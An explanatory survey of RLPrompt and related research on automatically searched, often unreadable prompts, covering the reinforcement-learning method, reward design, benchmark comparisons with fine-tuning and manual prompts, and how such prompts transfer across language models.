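# RLPrompt and the finding that unreadable prompts can steer language models

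## What is RLPrompt, and how does it find a prompt?

RLPrompt uses reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and reward, to search for short prompts that steer a language model through a task. In *RLPrompt*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2022) tested the method on classifying and rewriting short texts. Many of the prompts it found were ungrammatical strings with no evident meaning, yet they matched or beat many of the alternatives and kept much of their effect with other language models.

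A language model is a neural network trained on a large body of text to predict missing text. It processes text as tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. For any gap in a text, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The models discussed here have vocabularies of about 50,000 tokens. RoBERTa, which did most of the classifying in these experiments, is a masked model, which means it fills a blank anywhere in a sentence using the words on both sides. GPT-2 is a left-to-right model, which continues a text using only the preceding words.

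Fine-tuning adapts such a model to a particular job by updating its weights (the numbers it learned in training) on examples of the job. For a large model, this takes a lot of computation and leaves a separate copy to store for every job. Prompting instead adds a piece of text, the prompt, to the input and keeps the model frozen, which means its weights don't change. To sort film reviews, for example, one can put "It was" and a blank after each review and check whether the model gives "great" or "terrible" the higher probability. "Great" and "terrible" are label words, whose probabilities stand for the classes, and the frozen model that does the sorting is the task model.

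Results depend heavily on the wording of the prompt, so researchers began to automate the search for good prompts. A model converts each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. A soft prompt is a set of such vectors that an optimiser tunes. This is easier than searching for words because the numbers vary smoothly, so the optimiser can compute a gradient, meaning how a tiny change in each number would change the result, and use it to improve the prompt. But the tuned vectors correspond to no words and fit only one model. Computing the gradient also requires access to the model's internals, which companies that sell their models only as online services don't provide. A discrete prompt consists of actual tokens, so anyone can write it down and use it with any model.

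Discrete prompts are hard to find because there are no intermediate values between tokens, so the search has no gradient to follow. Testing every prompt is also impractical. With 50,000 candidate tokens for each position, there are about 3 × 10^23 possible five-token prompts, and testing them at a billion per second would take about ten million years.

*AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) used the gradient to guide which tokens to swap. The method starts with a row of blanks next to the input. For one position at a time, it uses the gradient to estimate which replacement tokens would most raise the probability of the right answers. It then runs the model on a shortlist of 10 to 100 of these, keeps the best and repeats. The best prompt it found for judging sentiment with RoBERTa was "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally", so unreadable prompts existed before RLPrompt. Shin and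 colleagues acknowledged that the method needs labelled data, that the step-by-step search is sometimes brittle, and that on imbalanced training data the prompts often just made the most common label more probable. The method also needs the task model's gradients, and Deng and colleagues add that its approximations make training unstable, particularly with few examples.

### A small network that writes prompts

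Deng and colleagues trained a second network, the policy network, to write prompts, rather than editing tokens directly. The search is then over the policy network's weights, which have a gradient, unlike the tokens. *p1* (2026), a later paper on prompt search, lists RLPrompt as an early example of this approach.

Most of the policy network is distilGPT-2, a small left-to-right language model whose 82 million parameters are frozen. RLPrompt adds a trainable block with one hidden layer of 2,048 units just before the output stage, which turns a vector into token probabilities. The block takes a vector of 768 numbers and outputs an altered one of the same size. Training changes only the block's 3.1 million parameters, equal to 3.8 per cent of distilGPT-2's count.

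For a classification task, the network starts from a single placeholder word, "classification". It gives every possible first token a probability and draws one at random from the 256 most likely. It then does the same for each following token, given the ones before it, until the prompt reaches its full length of two or five tokens. Once the network has generated 16 prompts, the task model uses each one to classify every training example. There are only 16 examples per class, a setting known as few-shot learning. The task model's answers determine a reward for each prompt, and the learning algorithm adjusts the block to make prompts with high rewards more likely.

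This cycle runs 6,000 times for two-token prompts and 12,000 times for five-token prompts, which takes 1.5 to 4 hours on one graphics card. A five-token search therefore tries at most 192,000 of the 3 × 10^23 possible prompts.

Such a small sample can suffice only if the algorithm learns a lot from each attempt, and here it faces an awkward problem. The reward arrives when the prompt is complete, with no indication of which token earned it. RLPrompt uses soft Q-learning, a technique from robotics that Guo, Tan and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient (Soft) Q-Learning for Text Generation with Limited Good Data*, had adapted to text. The algorithm treats the network's raw output for each token as a value, Q: an estimate of the reward to come if that token goes next. Values become probabilities by the formula

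p(token) = exp(Q(token)/α) / (sum of exp(Q/α) over all tokens).

"Soft" refers to the objective, which adds a bonus for randomness to the reward, with α setting the size of the bonus. This bonus keeps the network trying alternatives instead of settling on the first prompt that does well.

In the ideal solution, with α set to 1 and future rewards undiscounted, the value of the text so far at every position in the prompt equals the final reward minus the sum of the log-probabilities of the tokens still to come. Training reduces the difference between the two sides of this equation, so the final reward can directly correct the estimates at every position. Because each token's probability depends on the values of all the others, one update adjusts all 50,000 values, whereas conventional Q-learning would adjust only the value of the token it had tried. RLPrompt uses only the on-policy part of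 the algorithm, which learns from prompts the network has just written, and uses no human-written prompts in training.

RLPrompt computes gradients only through the policy network, so the task model can remain a black box that takes in text and returns results. For classification, the reward described below requires the probabilities of the label words, so a service that returns only finished text would not be enough.

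After training, the network stops drawing tokens at random and picks the most probable one at each position, which gives one fixed prompt. Deng and colleagues measured performance on a separate validation set every 10 steps and, for each run, tested the three prompts with the highest validation accuracy. They then discarded the trained block, leaving only a handful of tokens. More recent work keeps the model that writes the prompts. In *RLPE*, Singhal, Maamari and Tambwekar (2026) trained a language model with 9 billion parameters to review ten of a task model's graded attempts and write a prompt that addresses the failures. The trained model can also write prompts for task models it never trained with.

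### From answers to rewards

For sentiment classification, the review and the prompt go into the template "[Input] [Prompt] [MASK]", where [MASK] is the blank. The reward is based on the probability of the right label word minus the highest probability among the wrong ones. This gap is positive when the task model's answer is right and negative when it is wrong. Deng and colleagues multiply positive gaps by 200 and negative gaps by 180, values they chose using the validation set, and average the results over all training examples.

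Suppose that with some prompt, RoBERTa gives "great" a probability of 0.6 and "terrible" 0.3. The reward is 60 if the review is positive, because the gap is 0.3, and −54 if it is negative, because the gap is −0.3.

A simpler reward would be the probability of the right label word. Deng and colleagues avoided it because the policy network may then find prompts that force one label on every input, much like the majority-label prompts that AutoPrompt produced. In a hypothetical set with equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, a prompt that always gives "great" a probability of 0.95 and "terrible" 0.05 averages a reward of 0.5 under the simpler scheme. A prompt that classifies every review correctly, with 0.6 for the right word and 0.3 for the other, averages only 0.6. Under the gap reward, the one-label prompt averages 9 and the accurate one 60.

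The two weights make this a piecewise reward, one of two devices meant to steady the training. Deng and colleagues describe such a reward as a smooth measure of progress plus a large, sudden bonus once the prompt reaches some goal. Their formula for classification has no sudden bonus. Its two branches meet at zero, so when a prompt tips an answer from wrong to right, the reward doesn't jump, but its slope becomes steeper by a ninth. In the invented case, the subtraction is what keeps the one-label prompt's average reward near zero, and the unequal weights slightly hurt, because with equal weights that average would be exactly zero. Still, when Deng and colleagues compared five runs with and without the piecewise component on each of two datasets, the runs that had it reached strong prompts more consistently.

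The other device, normalisation, matters most in the second task, text style transfer. Here the task model is GPT-2, in sizes from 82 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and it has to rewrite a sentence in another style, such as turning a negative restaurant review into a positive one. There are no reference rewrites to train on. The reward is the sum of two automatic scores, one for how much of the original content the rewrite keeps and one for how strongly it shows the target style.

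Sentences differ in difficulty. Where changing one word is enough, almost any prompt scores well, and raw rewards would then reflect the sentence more than the prompt. So the policy network, which in this task receives the sentence as its input, writes four prompts for each sentence, and the training converts their rewards into z-scores:

z = (reward − mean reward for this sentence) / standard deviation for this sentence.

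RLPrompt converts the rewards for each sentence to z-scores, so rewards of 80, 84, 88 and 92 on an easy sentence become the same four numbers as rewards of 20, 24, 28 and 32 on a hard one. Without this step, training easily collapsed under the original settings. To make the comparison fair, Deng and colleagues gave the version without z-scores its own reward scale, but it still did worse and varied more over five runs.

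For classification, RLPrompt tests every prompt on the same examples, so it normalises rewards across the 16 prompts in a batch. A prompt's normalised reward is positive only if its original reward exceeds the batch average. Normalisation also cancels out the absolute size of the weights 200 and 180, so only their ratio of ten to nine affects what the network learns.

### No reward for readable prompts

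The classification reward depends only on the probabilities of the label words, so it doesn't measure whether the prompt is grammatical or meaningful. In style transfer, the reward scores the content and style of the sentence GPT-2 writes, but not the prompt itself. Training therefore favors a string of word fragments over a clear English instruction if the fragments raise the reward even slightly more. In an earlier experiment with prompts, Guo and colleagues, three of whom also worked on RLPrompt, didn't score the prompt itself either. They rewarded the fluency of the text the prompted model wrote, and noted that the prompts did not have to be readable.

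*BayesPrompt* (Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues, 2026) expresses the omission in terms of probability, for search methods other than RLPrompt. Those methods look for the question q that makes a given answer a most probable, by minimising −log P(a|q). Far more strings achieve this than people would ever write, and a search with no preference among them tends to end at an unreadable one. In the paper's tests, adding −log P(q), a penalty on improbable text, was not enough by itself. Token searches that started from random strings still returned unreadable prompts, so the way a search moves through the possible prompts evidently matters as well.

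*Hard Prompts Made Interpretable* (Choi, Bae and colleagues, 2024) argues that RLPrompt's policy network overestimates the value of some improbable tokens. The network's trainable block outputs only 768 numbers, from which the frozen output stage must compute values for some 50,000 tokens, so errors are unavoidable. Training gives most weight to tokens to which the network already assigns high probability, so the larger errors collect among the improbable ones. Some of those get values that are far too high, and the search keeps trying them. If this is right, RLPrompt's design favours odd tokens, and the reward does not correct for this.

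Deng and colleagues also ran a version of the search that produces readable prompts. They kept the same reward but limited the policy network's choice at each position to the 20 tokens to which GPT-2 assigns the highest probability, given the preceding tokens.

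## How well did the prompts work, and did they have to be unreadable?

Deng and colleagues tested classification with RoBERTa-large on eleven datasets, seven of them in the main paper. Four of the seven (SST-2, Yelp Polarity, MR and CR) require telling positive reviews from negative ones. Two more (SST-5 and Yelp) require grading reviews on a five-step scale from "terrible" to "great", and AG's News requires sorting news articles into four topics. The appendix adds Subj (subjective or objective sentences), TREC (six types of question), Yahoo (ten topics) and DBPedia (14 categories of encyclopedia article).

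Fine-tuning is the only rival method that changes RoBERTa's weights. Manual prompts are short phrases such as "It was", and instructions describe the task in full. The in-context method puts one solved example per class before each input. Black-box tuning adjusts a soft prompt without gradients, and its best version here combined 50 soft tokens with ordinary text. The table gives average accuracy as a percentage.

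| Method | Seven main datasets | Four appendix datasets | All eleven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 69.5 | 84.1 | 74.8 |
| RLPrompt, five tokens | 75.8 | 68.0 | 73.0 |
| Black-box tuning, best version | 74.7 | 64.6 | 71.0 |
| Soft prompt tuning | 69.2 | 66.6 | 68.3 |
| In-context examples | 72.2 | 48.6 | 63.6 |
| Manual prompts | 68.6 | 40.2 | 58.3 |
| AutoPrompt | 56.7 | 54.1 | 55.7 |
| Instructions | 66.7 | 28.5 | 52.8 |

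Deng and colleagues report the two groups separately, so the last column is recalculated from the individual scores. This also corrects an error in the paper, which gives the instructions' average on the main datasets as 58.5, although the seven entries average 66.7.

RLPrompt has the best average of the methods that keep RoBERTa frozen, although it leads black-box tuning by only 1.1 points on the seven main datasets. Even its two-token prompts average 74.4 on those seven. RLPrompt beats fine-tuning on five of the eleven datasets, all sentiment tasks, but fine-tuning is ahead on the other six and has the higher overall average. The abstract claims superior performance over a wide range of fine-tuning and prompting methods, but RLPrompt's average is higher than fine-tuning's only on the main seven.

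Deng and colleagues attribute fine-tuning's lead on Yahoo and DBPedia to the amount of training data. With 16 examples per class, DBPedia has 224 training examples and SST-2 has only 32. But Subj also has only 32, and fine-tuning still wins there by 89.0 to 81.2. A likelier reason on Subj is that RoBERTa can barely do the task to begin with. The manual prompt scores 51.5, where guessing would give about 50, compared with 82.8 on SST-2. Fine-tuning can add new associations to the model, while a prompt can only use those it already has. Choi and colleagues suggest that Yahoo is also difficult because the reward doesn't directly indicate the right label, which makes the search harder with ten labels.

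The comparison also leaves out a stronger form of fine-tuning. Gao, Fisch and Chen (2020), in *Making Pre-trained Language Models Better Few-shot Learners*, put "It was" and a blank after each review, as in prompting, then updated the weights so that the model filled the blank correctly. Deng and colleagues mention this approach and object to the resources it requires, but they don't test it. Both papers used RoBERTa-large and 16 examples per class, so their scores are roughly comparable, though the random draws of examples differ. RLPrompt and prompt-based fine-tuning score within a point of each other on SST-2, MR and CR. On the other three shared datasets, prompt-based fine-tuning scores much higher: 47.4 to 41.4 on SST-5, 91.2 to 81.2 on Subj and 84.8 to 57.6 on TREC.

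Even ordinary fine-tuning scored higher than RLPrompt when Gao and colleagues ran it. It averaged 76.3 over these six datasets, compared with 74.9 for RLPrompt and 72.5 for fine-tuning in Deng and colleagues' runs. Gao and colleagues tried several training settings for each draw of examples, while Deng and colleagues list only one, which may explain some of the difference between the two fine-tuning averages. RLPrompt's main advantage is therefore that it works without changing the model or looking inside it, rather than its accuracy.

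Choi and colleagues closely reproduced RLPrompt's scores. They ran its official code with a different policy model, OPT-125M, and averaged 81.6 on seven of the eleven datasets, compared with 82.0 for the original scores on the same seven.

Deng and colleagues also tested whether the results depend on the choice of label words. On SST-2 they hardly do. Replacing "terrible" and "great" with "bad" and "good" lowers RLPrompt's accuracy from 92.8 to 91.2 and the manual prompt's from 82.8 to 79.7. The paper describes the results on AG's News as similar, but the label words matter much more there. Replacing "World, Sports, Business, Tech" with "Global, Athletics, Finance, Technology" lowers RLPrompt's accuracy from 77.6 to 65.3, and its lead over the manual prompt is less than two points with either set.

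### Rewriting reviews

In the style-transfer tests, GPT-2 had to turn negative Yelp reviews into positive ones and vice versa. For every method, Deng and colleagues generated 32 candidate rewrites of each sentence and kept the one with the highest reward. Their main measure, the joint score, multiplies each rewrite's scores for content, style and fluency, then averages the products over the test set. A rewrite that fails on any one of the three therefore gets a product close to zero.

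RLPrompt scored 61.4 with GPT-2-xl, the largest version of GPT-2. Three manual prompts averaged 53.4, and DiRR, a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned for the task with reinforcement learning, scored 59.6. RLPrompt's score fell with each smaller model, to 46.0 with distilGPT-2.

The averages hide how much the prompts differ. The next table lists individual prompts in their to-positive form, with scores that cover both directions.

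| Prompt | Origin | Content | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (none) | | 37.4 | 33.6 |
| "Here is a rewrite of the text, which is more positive" | manual | 72.1 | 62.3 |
| "Change the following sentence from negative sentiment to positive sentiment but keep its semantics" | manual | 60.4 | 50.5 |
| "Rewrite the sentence to be happier but have the same meaning" | manual | 60.2 | 47.4 |
| "Dutch English excellent Correct (>" | RLPrompt | 71.5 | 62.8 |
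| "Difference experiences (- contrasting experience" | RLPrompt | 73.8 | 62.6 |
| "Parameters Comparison )=( Compare either" | RLPrompt | 71.0 | 58.9 |

The best manual prompt, which also puts "Here is some text:" before the review, comes from earlier work. It trails the best learned prompt by half a point, which is less than the learned prompt's standard error of 0.9. RLPrompt's advantage over manual writing here is consistency. All three of its prompts do well, while two of the three manual prompts do much worse than the best one, even though they look just as sensible.

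A prompt like "Parameters Comparison )=( Compare either" can work without mentioning a positive tone, and the row without a prompt helps explain why. With no prompt, the chosen rewrites already score 94.8 for style, slightly above RLPrompt's 94.2. The style evidently comes from choosing among 32 candidates using a reward that includes style. The prompt improves the content by getting GPT-2 to restate the sentence instead of writing something else. Words such as "Comparison" and "Difference" may help because they suggest two related texts, though Deng and colleagues didn't test this.

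The automatic scores probably overstate RLPrompt's performance a little, because the content measure in the joint score was also part of its training reward. DiRR scores higher on two other measures. Five graduate students rated 100 rewrites from each system on a scale of 1 to 5, and the combined ratings were 4.72 for DiRR, 4.63 for RLPrompt and 4.49 for manual prompts. The students' agreement was only fair, with a kappa of 0.35 (1 would be perfect), so small gaps mean little. On BLEU, which counts the word sequences a rewrite shares with one written by a person, DiRR scored 30.0 and RLPrompt 24.2.

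The learned prompts outperformed the manual ones more clearly in a second experiment, on converting text between Shakespeare's English and modern English. RLPrompt had only 100 examples per style. Its three prompts scored between 25.4 and 28.3, while the three manual prompts scored between 21.4 and 22.6.

### Relevant words in odd prompts

The prompts described as "unreadable" differ considerably. All three prompts for producing Shakespeare's English contain the fragment "Psal", alongside "Sanskrit thereto", "Quran" or "Ethiop". These don't read as instructions, but they do suggest old or scriptural writing.

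Deng and colleagues noticed the same thing in classification. Prompts for sentiment kept including words such as "Absolutely", "Totally", "downright" and "VERY", and prompts for news topics included "Reports", "Staff" and "Stories". They called these "strong words" and combined some of them by hand into new prompts. With RoBERTa-large on SST-2, "Absolutely" alone reached 91.7 per cent, compared with an average of 92.5 for the five-token search. It may help because a verdict such as "great" or "terrible" often follows an intensifier. On AG's News, "Reviewer Stories" reached 81.0, compared with 80.2 for the five-token search and 76.9 for the manual prompt "News:".

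Combining the strong words has no consistent effect on accuracy. On SST-2, "Downright" scores 80.6% and "Really downright" 90.4%, but "Absolutely Absolutely" scores 89.2%, lower than a single "Absolutely". With GPT-2-large, the same repetition lowers accuracy much more, from 87.8% to 72.3%.

Other prompts contain nothing a reader could recognise. The string "imentariesariesaryary", made of word fragments, can reach 80 per cent accuracy on AG's News with RoBERTa-large, about the same as the relevant English words "Reviewer Stories". For sentiment, many of the prompts are better described as ungrammatical keywords than as "gibberish", the paper's usual term. However, it took the search to find those keywords, and the manual prompt, "It was", scores nearly nine points lower than "Absolutely".

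### What happens when the search must be fluent

To see whether readable prompts could do as well, Deng and colleagues repeated the sentiment-transfer search with each token limited to GPT-2's 20 most likely. Average perplexity, which is high when a language model gives a text low probability, fell from about 254,000 to 82. The prompts became phrases like "I love my life (" and "The best is good". Their joint scores were 47.4, 46.0 and 46.7, about 15 points below those from the unrestricted search.

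Almost all of the loss is in content, which fell from 72.1 to 52.4, while style and fluency rose slightly. This is consistent with the wording of the phrases, which express the desired mood but don't ask for a rewrite.

Deng and colleagues conclude that good prompts are often incoherent and that language models use prompts differently from people. The experiment shows that this particular restriction hurts performance, but not that readability does, because the best manual prompt is readable and practically ties with the best unreadable one. The restricted search couldn't have found that manual prompt, which is longer than five tokens and has text on both sides of the review. The restriction is also severe, since 20 choices at each of five positions allow only 3.2 million of the possible prompts. A prompt could begin with "Rewrite" only if GPT-2 ranked that among the 20 most likely opening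 tokens.

So prompts for sentiment transfer didn't have to be unreadable to perform well. The Shakespeare results are less clear, since no manual prompt came close to RLPrompt's, but Deng and colleagues tried only three. In *PRL*, Batorski, Kosmala and Swoboda (2025) found that readable prompts clearly outscored RLPrompt's published ones on average on a newer model, though Deng and colleagues had optimised theirs for RoBERTa.

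Gentler restrictions have had mixed results. Choi and colleagues excluded only the least likely 80 per cent of tokens at each step, and changed the randomness bonus so that the search gives most tokens zero probability. Their prompts averaged 82.8 per cent on the seven classification datasets, a little better than the 81.6 from their rerun of RLPrompt. For SST-2, RLPrompt produced "o overall downright just downright", while their method produced "This language delivery feels consistently", which is closer to English but still not something a person would write for the purpose.

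*Toward Human Readable Prompt Tuning* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2022) used a gradient-based search on GPT-2-large and added a small penalty for improbable text. The penalty raised accuracy on all three datasets, from 87.6 to 88.9 on SST-2, from 75.3 to 86.4 on Amazon reviews and from 74.6 to 76.4 on AG's News. It may have helped by keeping the search away from strings that work only on the training examples.

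In *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts*, Patel, Wang and colleagues (2025) added a perplexity penalty to RLPrompt's reward. With distilGPT-2 as the task model, accuracy on SST-2 fell from 81 to 71 per cent, and the prompt became no easier to understand, changing from "Role Owner Media Widget profoundly" to "Buffer Response Pattern Cache absolutely". In both prompts, only the intensifier at the end has any bearing on reviews. When Patel and colleagues rewarded low perplexity alone, accuracy dropped to 50 per cent, the level of guessing, and the search produced "Site Style Set Style :". With 15-token prompts, the search settled on "Options" followed by a long run of "Info", because repetition makes each next token easy to predict.

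Perplexity is a poor measure of readability, and even a fluent prompt can give no hint of what it does. One of the best that Shi and colleagues found for SST-2 was "Kubrick, "The Shining", with a perplexity of 13 and an accuracy of 87.5 per cent. A garbled prompt from the same kind of search, with a perplexity above a million, scored 87.6. The first is readable and mentions a film, but few people would guess that it helps a model tell good reviews from bad. Another of their SST-2 prompts was the word "disappointing" followed by a full stop and two line breaks. A person might expect it to push every answer towards the negative, but it scored 84.4, against 66.5 with no prompt.

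## Do unreadable prompts work on other models?

Anyone can type a discrete prompt into any model, but it may not work on models other than the one it was trained on. RLPrompt rewards a prompt only for its effect on one task model, so the search could easily find a string that exploits that model's quirks. To test this, Deng and colleagues trained two-token prompts for SST-2, the film-review dataset, on seven models and ran each set on all seven. The table gives average accuracy over five runs. Rows are the models used in the search, and columns are the models that classified the reviews. Bold marks the accuracy of prompts on the model they were trained on. The paper's caption swaps rows and columns, but its axis labels and discussion support this reading.

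| Searched on | distil-RoBERTa | RoBERTa-base | RoBERTa-large | distil-GPT-2 | GPT-2-small | GPT-2-medium | GPT-2-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| distilRoBERTa | **78.5** | 79.5 | 77.2 | 65.5 | 59.3 | 61.4 | 59.8 |
| RoBERTa-base | 71.3 | **88.2** | 89.9 | 67.7 | 75.4 | 83.2 | 87.8 |
| RoBERTa-large | 76.8 | 84.6 | **90.7** | 68.8 | 75.9 | 80.9 | 78.8 |
| distilGPT-2 | 73.1 | 77.5 | 82.5 | **72.2** | 75.3 | 75.8 | 75.4 |
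| GPT-2-small | 79.3 | 80.9 | 86.7 | 66.7 | **80.5** | 75.1 | 83.8 |
| GPT-2-medium | 74.3 | 79.9 | 90.5 | 72.9 | 73.4 | **82.1** | 85.5 |
| GPT-2-large | 69.0 | 81.0 | 87.8 | 65.5 | 69.6 | 82.5 | **88.1** |

The prompts average 82.9 on their own models and 76.4 on the others. Guessing would give about 50, so on other models they keep roughly four fifths of their advantage over guessing. RoBERTa-large scores 90.5 with GPT-2-medium's prompts and 90.7 with its own, even though GPT-2-medium continues text and RoBERTa-large fills in blanks. Four of the six sets of prompts from other models also beat the manual prompt's score of 82.8 on RoBERTa-large.

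The prompts from distilRoBERTa did worst, with scores of 59.3 to 65.5 on the GPT-2 models. GPT-2-large scored 59.8 with these prompts, but it scored 66.5 on SST-2 with no prompt in Shi and colleagues' tests, so the prompts may have lowered its score.

Prompts don't appear to transfer better from smaller models to larger ones than in the other direction, when each score is compared with what the receiving model gets from its own prompts. Prompts moved to a larger model of the same family lose 6.8 points on average and those moved to a smaller one lose 4.6, though with only nine pairs in each direction the difference may be chance. Deng and colleagues conclude instead that prompts move well from smaller models to larger ones but decline sharply in the other direction, and they suggest searching on a small model to save compute and using the result on a large one. GPT-2-large's prompts do fall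 from 88.1 to 69.6 on GPT-2-small, but part of that fall reflects a weaker model, since GPT-2-small reaches only 80.5 with its own prompts.

The style-transfer results also weaken the case for reusing small models' prompts on larger ones. Deng and colleagues ran the prompts learned on each size of GPT-2 on every other size, and all of them beat random tokens. They also beat the manual prompts on the two smallest models, but the manual prompts generally did better on GPT-2-large and GPT-2-xl.

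The seven models in the classification test are closely related. RoBERTa and GPT-2 divide text into tokens in the same way, so a word fragment found with one is also a token in the other. Many of the prompts also contain strong words such as "Absolutely", which may work on any model trained on English. None of the models in either test has more than 1.5 billion parameters, and none was further trained to follow instructions.

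### Prompts fitted to one model

In *Can Discrete Information Extraction Prompts Generalize Across Language Models?*, Rakotonirina, Dessì and colleagues (2023) tried a wider range of models and found weaker transfer. They used AutoPrompt's gradient-guided search to find prompts that get models to recall facts. For example, given "Dante" and a prompt for the relation "place of birth", the model has to fill a blank with "Florence". The search finds a separate five-token prompt for each of 41 relations. One prompt for where something is located reads "contrasts slalomgraphers headquartered in".

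The fifteen models ranged from 60 million to 1.5 billion parameters. BERT-base, a masked model like RoBERTa, did best with its own prompts, getting 50.1 per cent of the facts right. On the other fourteen models, BERT-base's prompts average 25.2 per cent, calculated from the individual scores. Those models average 31.6 per cent with prompts searched on each of them and 21.1 per cent with manual prompts. The borrowed prompts beat the manual ones but fall short of the 26.9 per cent that would come from always giving the most common answer for each relation. That baseline is weak, even though it uses some advance knowledge of the answers.

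Even so, tokens transferred far better than soft prompts. RoBERTa-base got 32.3 per cent right with BERT-base's tokens and 2.3 per cent with BERT-base's soft prompts.

Rakotonirina and colleagues then split the search between two models, one proposing tokens and the other choosing among them. This can help modestly, but only with a suitable pair. With BERT-base proposing and T5-large choosing, the average over all fifteen models rose from 26.9 to 29.5, although BERT-base's own score fell from 50.1 to 41.1. Other pairs did worse. With T5-large proposing and GPT-2-medium choosing, the average was 16.0, below the 18.9 that each achieved alone.

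### Garbled versions of ordinary prompts

Another kind of search starts with an ordinary prompt and looks for a garbled one with the same effect. Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, had a language model write 100 replies to an ordinary prompt p*. They then searched for a string p that would make the same replies as probable as possible. Their measure of the distance between the two prompts is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

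d(p*, p) = average over replies of [log P(reply | p*) − log P(reply | p)].

The true value is zero only if both prompts give every possible reply the same probability. The search itself works much like AutoPrompt's.

For the prompt "Name two ways to aerate soil.", the search found "Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno", at a distance of 3.7. Melamed and colleagues also showed GPT-4 the replies and asked it to guess the prompt. Its guess, "How can I aerate soil in my garden?", was at a distance of 19.4. The garbled prompt is also closer in content, because it contains "ways" and "két", which is Hungarian for "two", while GPT-4's guess leaves out the number.

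To test transfer, researchers gave 13 other models 100 garbled prompts found on Vicuna-7B, a small chat model. GPT-4 rated from 1 to 3 how well each reply answered the original prompt. Vicuna-7B itself got the top rating for 71 of the 100 prompts, compared with 75 for Gemini Pro, 62 for GPT-4, 54 for Claude 3 Sonnet and 36 for Claude 3 Haiku. Every model except Haiku got the top rating for more than 50.

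These prompts transfer much better than AutoPrompt's, and to much larger models, although newer versions have since replaced those models. But the comparison doesn't include ratings for the original prompts, so some of the failures may have nothing to do with the garbling. The searches also started from GPT-4's readable guesses, so words left over from those guesses may explain part of the success.

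The studies disagree about how model size affects transfer. Melamed and colleagues compared Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and found that prompts transferred well from larger models to smaller ones but less well the other way. Deng and colleagues reported the reverse. Rakotonirina and colleagues found that prompts from larger models lost more accuracy on average when moved (a correlation of 0.6), but they had no clear explanation for this. The three studies also measure transfer differently. Melamed and colleagues compare a prompt's distance on the new model with its distance on the old one, while Rakotonirina and colleagues compare its accuracy with that of the new model's own prompts. There isn't yet a good basis for a general rule about size.

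In *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) included a control that the evil twins test lacked. They shuffled the words of an ordinary passage, inserted exclamation marks, and then swapped tokens to maximize the chance that two models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, would reproduce the original when asked to translate the string into ordinary language. In the tests, they gave a model the garbled passage with a question in plain English.

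One set had passages about invented things, so that models couldn't answer from memory. The other had 100 fairly simple arithmetic problems. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the two models used in the search and five others: two sizes of Llama 3, Gemma 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o.

| Passage | Invented facts, search models | Invented facts, other models | Arithmetic, search models | Arithmetic, other models |
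|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93 | 98 | 74 | 88 |
| Shuffled, with exclamation marks | 48 | 54 | 16 | 27 |
| Garbled by the search | 90 | 80 | 31 | 54 |

With shuffled keywords alone, the other models answer 54 per cent of the questions about invented facts. The search adds 26 points to that score and 27 points on the arithmetic problems. These gains are good evidence that the search adds something other models can use beyond a shuffled set of the right words.

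Models still do much worse on garbled arithmetic problems than on the originals. These problems usually have several connected sentences, so a model has to work out what each number refers to. Results also varied widely between models. Llama-3-70B solved 75 per cent of the garbled problems and Gemma-2-9B solved 41 per cent, although both solved at least 97 per cent of the originals.

Duan and colleagues also fine-tuned models on 1,000 instructions with their answers, garbling the instructions but leaving the answers readable. Llama-3-70B then scored 74.8 on MixEval, a collection of test questions, compared with 76.0 after training on the readable instructions and 63.1 after training with the instructions left blank. Llama-3-8B's scores were closer together, at 54.7 for garbled training instructions, 55.7 for readable ones and 51.6 for blank ones, because the answers alone taught that model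 most of what it needed.

### Broken examples and gibberish on newer models

In *Evolving Prompts In-Context*, Wang, Hu and Bing (2025) asked whether unreadable prompts are still competitive on a newer model trained to follow instructions. Wang had also worked on RLPrompt. The paper's method starts with a solved example of the task and deletes tokens without adding or reordering any. It copies the prompt many times, removes one to four random tokens from each copy, keeps the copies that work best and repeats the process.

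On six classification datasets, Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 69.6 per cent with one intact example and 77.5 after the example was pruned. It averaged 75.8 with Promptbreeder, which uses a language model to rewrite instructions, and 67.5 with RLPrompt, lower than with the intact example. RLPrompt beat the intact example on Subj, by 82.9 to 66.7, but scored only 42.4 to the example's 61.9 on SNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another.

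RLPrompt did much worse at rewriting reviews when the model had only one attempt. Its joint score was 51.0 with GPT-2 and 54.4 with Llama-3-8B-Instruct when the best of 32 candidates was used, as in the original tests. With a single output, it fell to 10.4 and 4.1, so the Llama result depended almost entirely on choosing among many candidates. An intact example scored 54.4 on the Llama model with a single output.

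The pruned prompts are ungrammatical, but often still readable. With one of them, "Let's work out step by step sure we right answer", InstructGPT solved 86.7 per cent of a set of arithmetic problems, compared with 81.5 per cent with the full sentence. Minor changes to the separators and wording around the example also affected pruned prompts, whose accuracy on SNLI ranged from 60.8 to 75.1 per cent.

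In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) mainly studied readable prompts with no connection to the task, such as instructions in the style of a secret ritual, but they also tested gibberish. They instructed a language model to write candidates in which 65 to 90 per cent of the tokens were meaningless, and kept those that produced the most right answers. They used the chosen text as a system prompt, which sets a model's general behaviour before the user's question.

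On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Qwen3.5-27B scored 55.2 per cent with gibberish prompts. It scored 41.1 with the best of seven standard prompts and 49.6 with PromptWizard, which optimises instructions for the task. Scores move in steps of 1.11 points, which implies about 90 questions, so gibberish led the best standard prompt by about 13 questions. The three smaller models showed no comparable gain. Gibberish scored 29.3 on both Qwen3.5-0.8B and Llama-3.2-1B, where the best standard prompts scored 36.7 and 40.0, and it led by only a point on OLMo-3-7B.

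The gibberish also included plain English instructions to answer directly and finish with a letter. These were up to about 20 words long, plus a rule for the last line. Batorski and colleagues compare the gibberish with standard prompts and readable, irrelevant ones, but not with these instructions alone.

The English in the prompts may well have mattered. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, Qwen3.5-27B scored only 47 to 83 per cent with the standard prompts, while the much smaller OLMo-3-7B scored 89 per cent with PromptWizard. The larger model can surely do the arithmetic, so it may often have run out of space or finished in the wrong format. A short instruction about how to answer could fix that without the nonsense around it.

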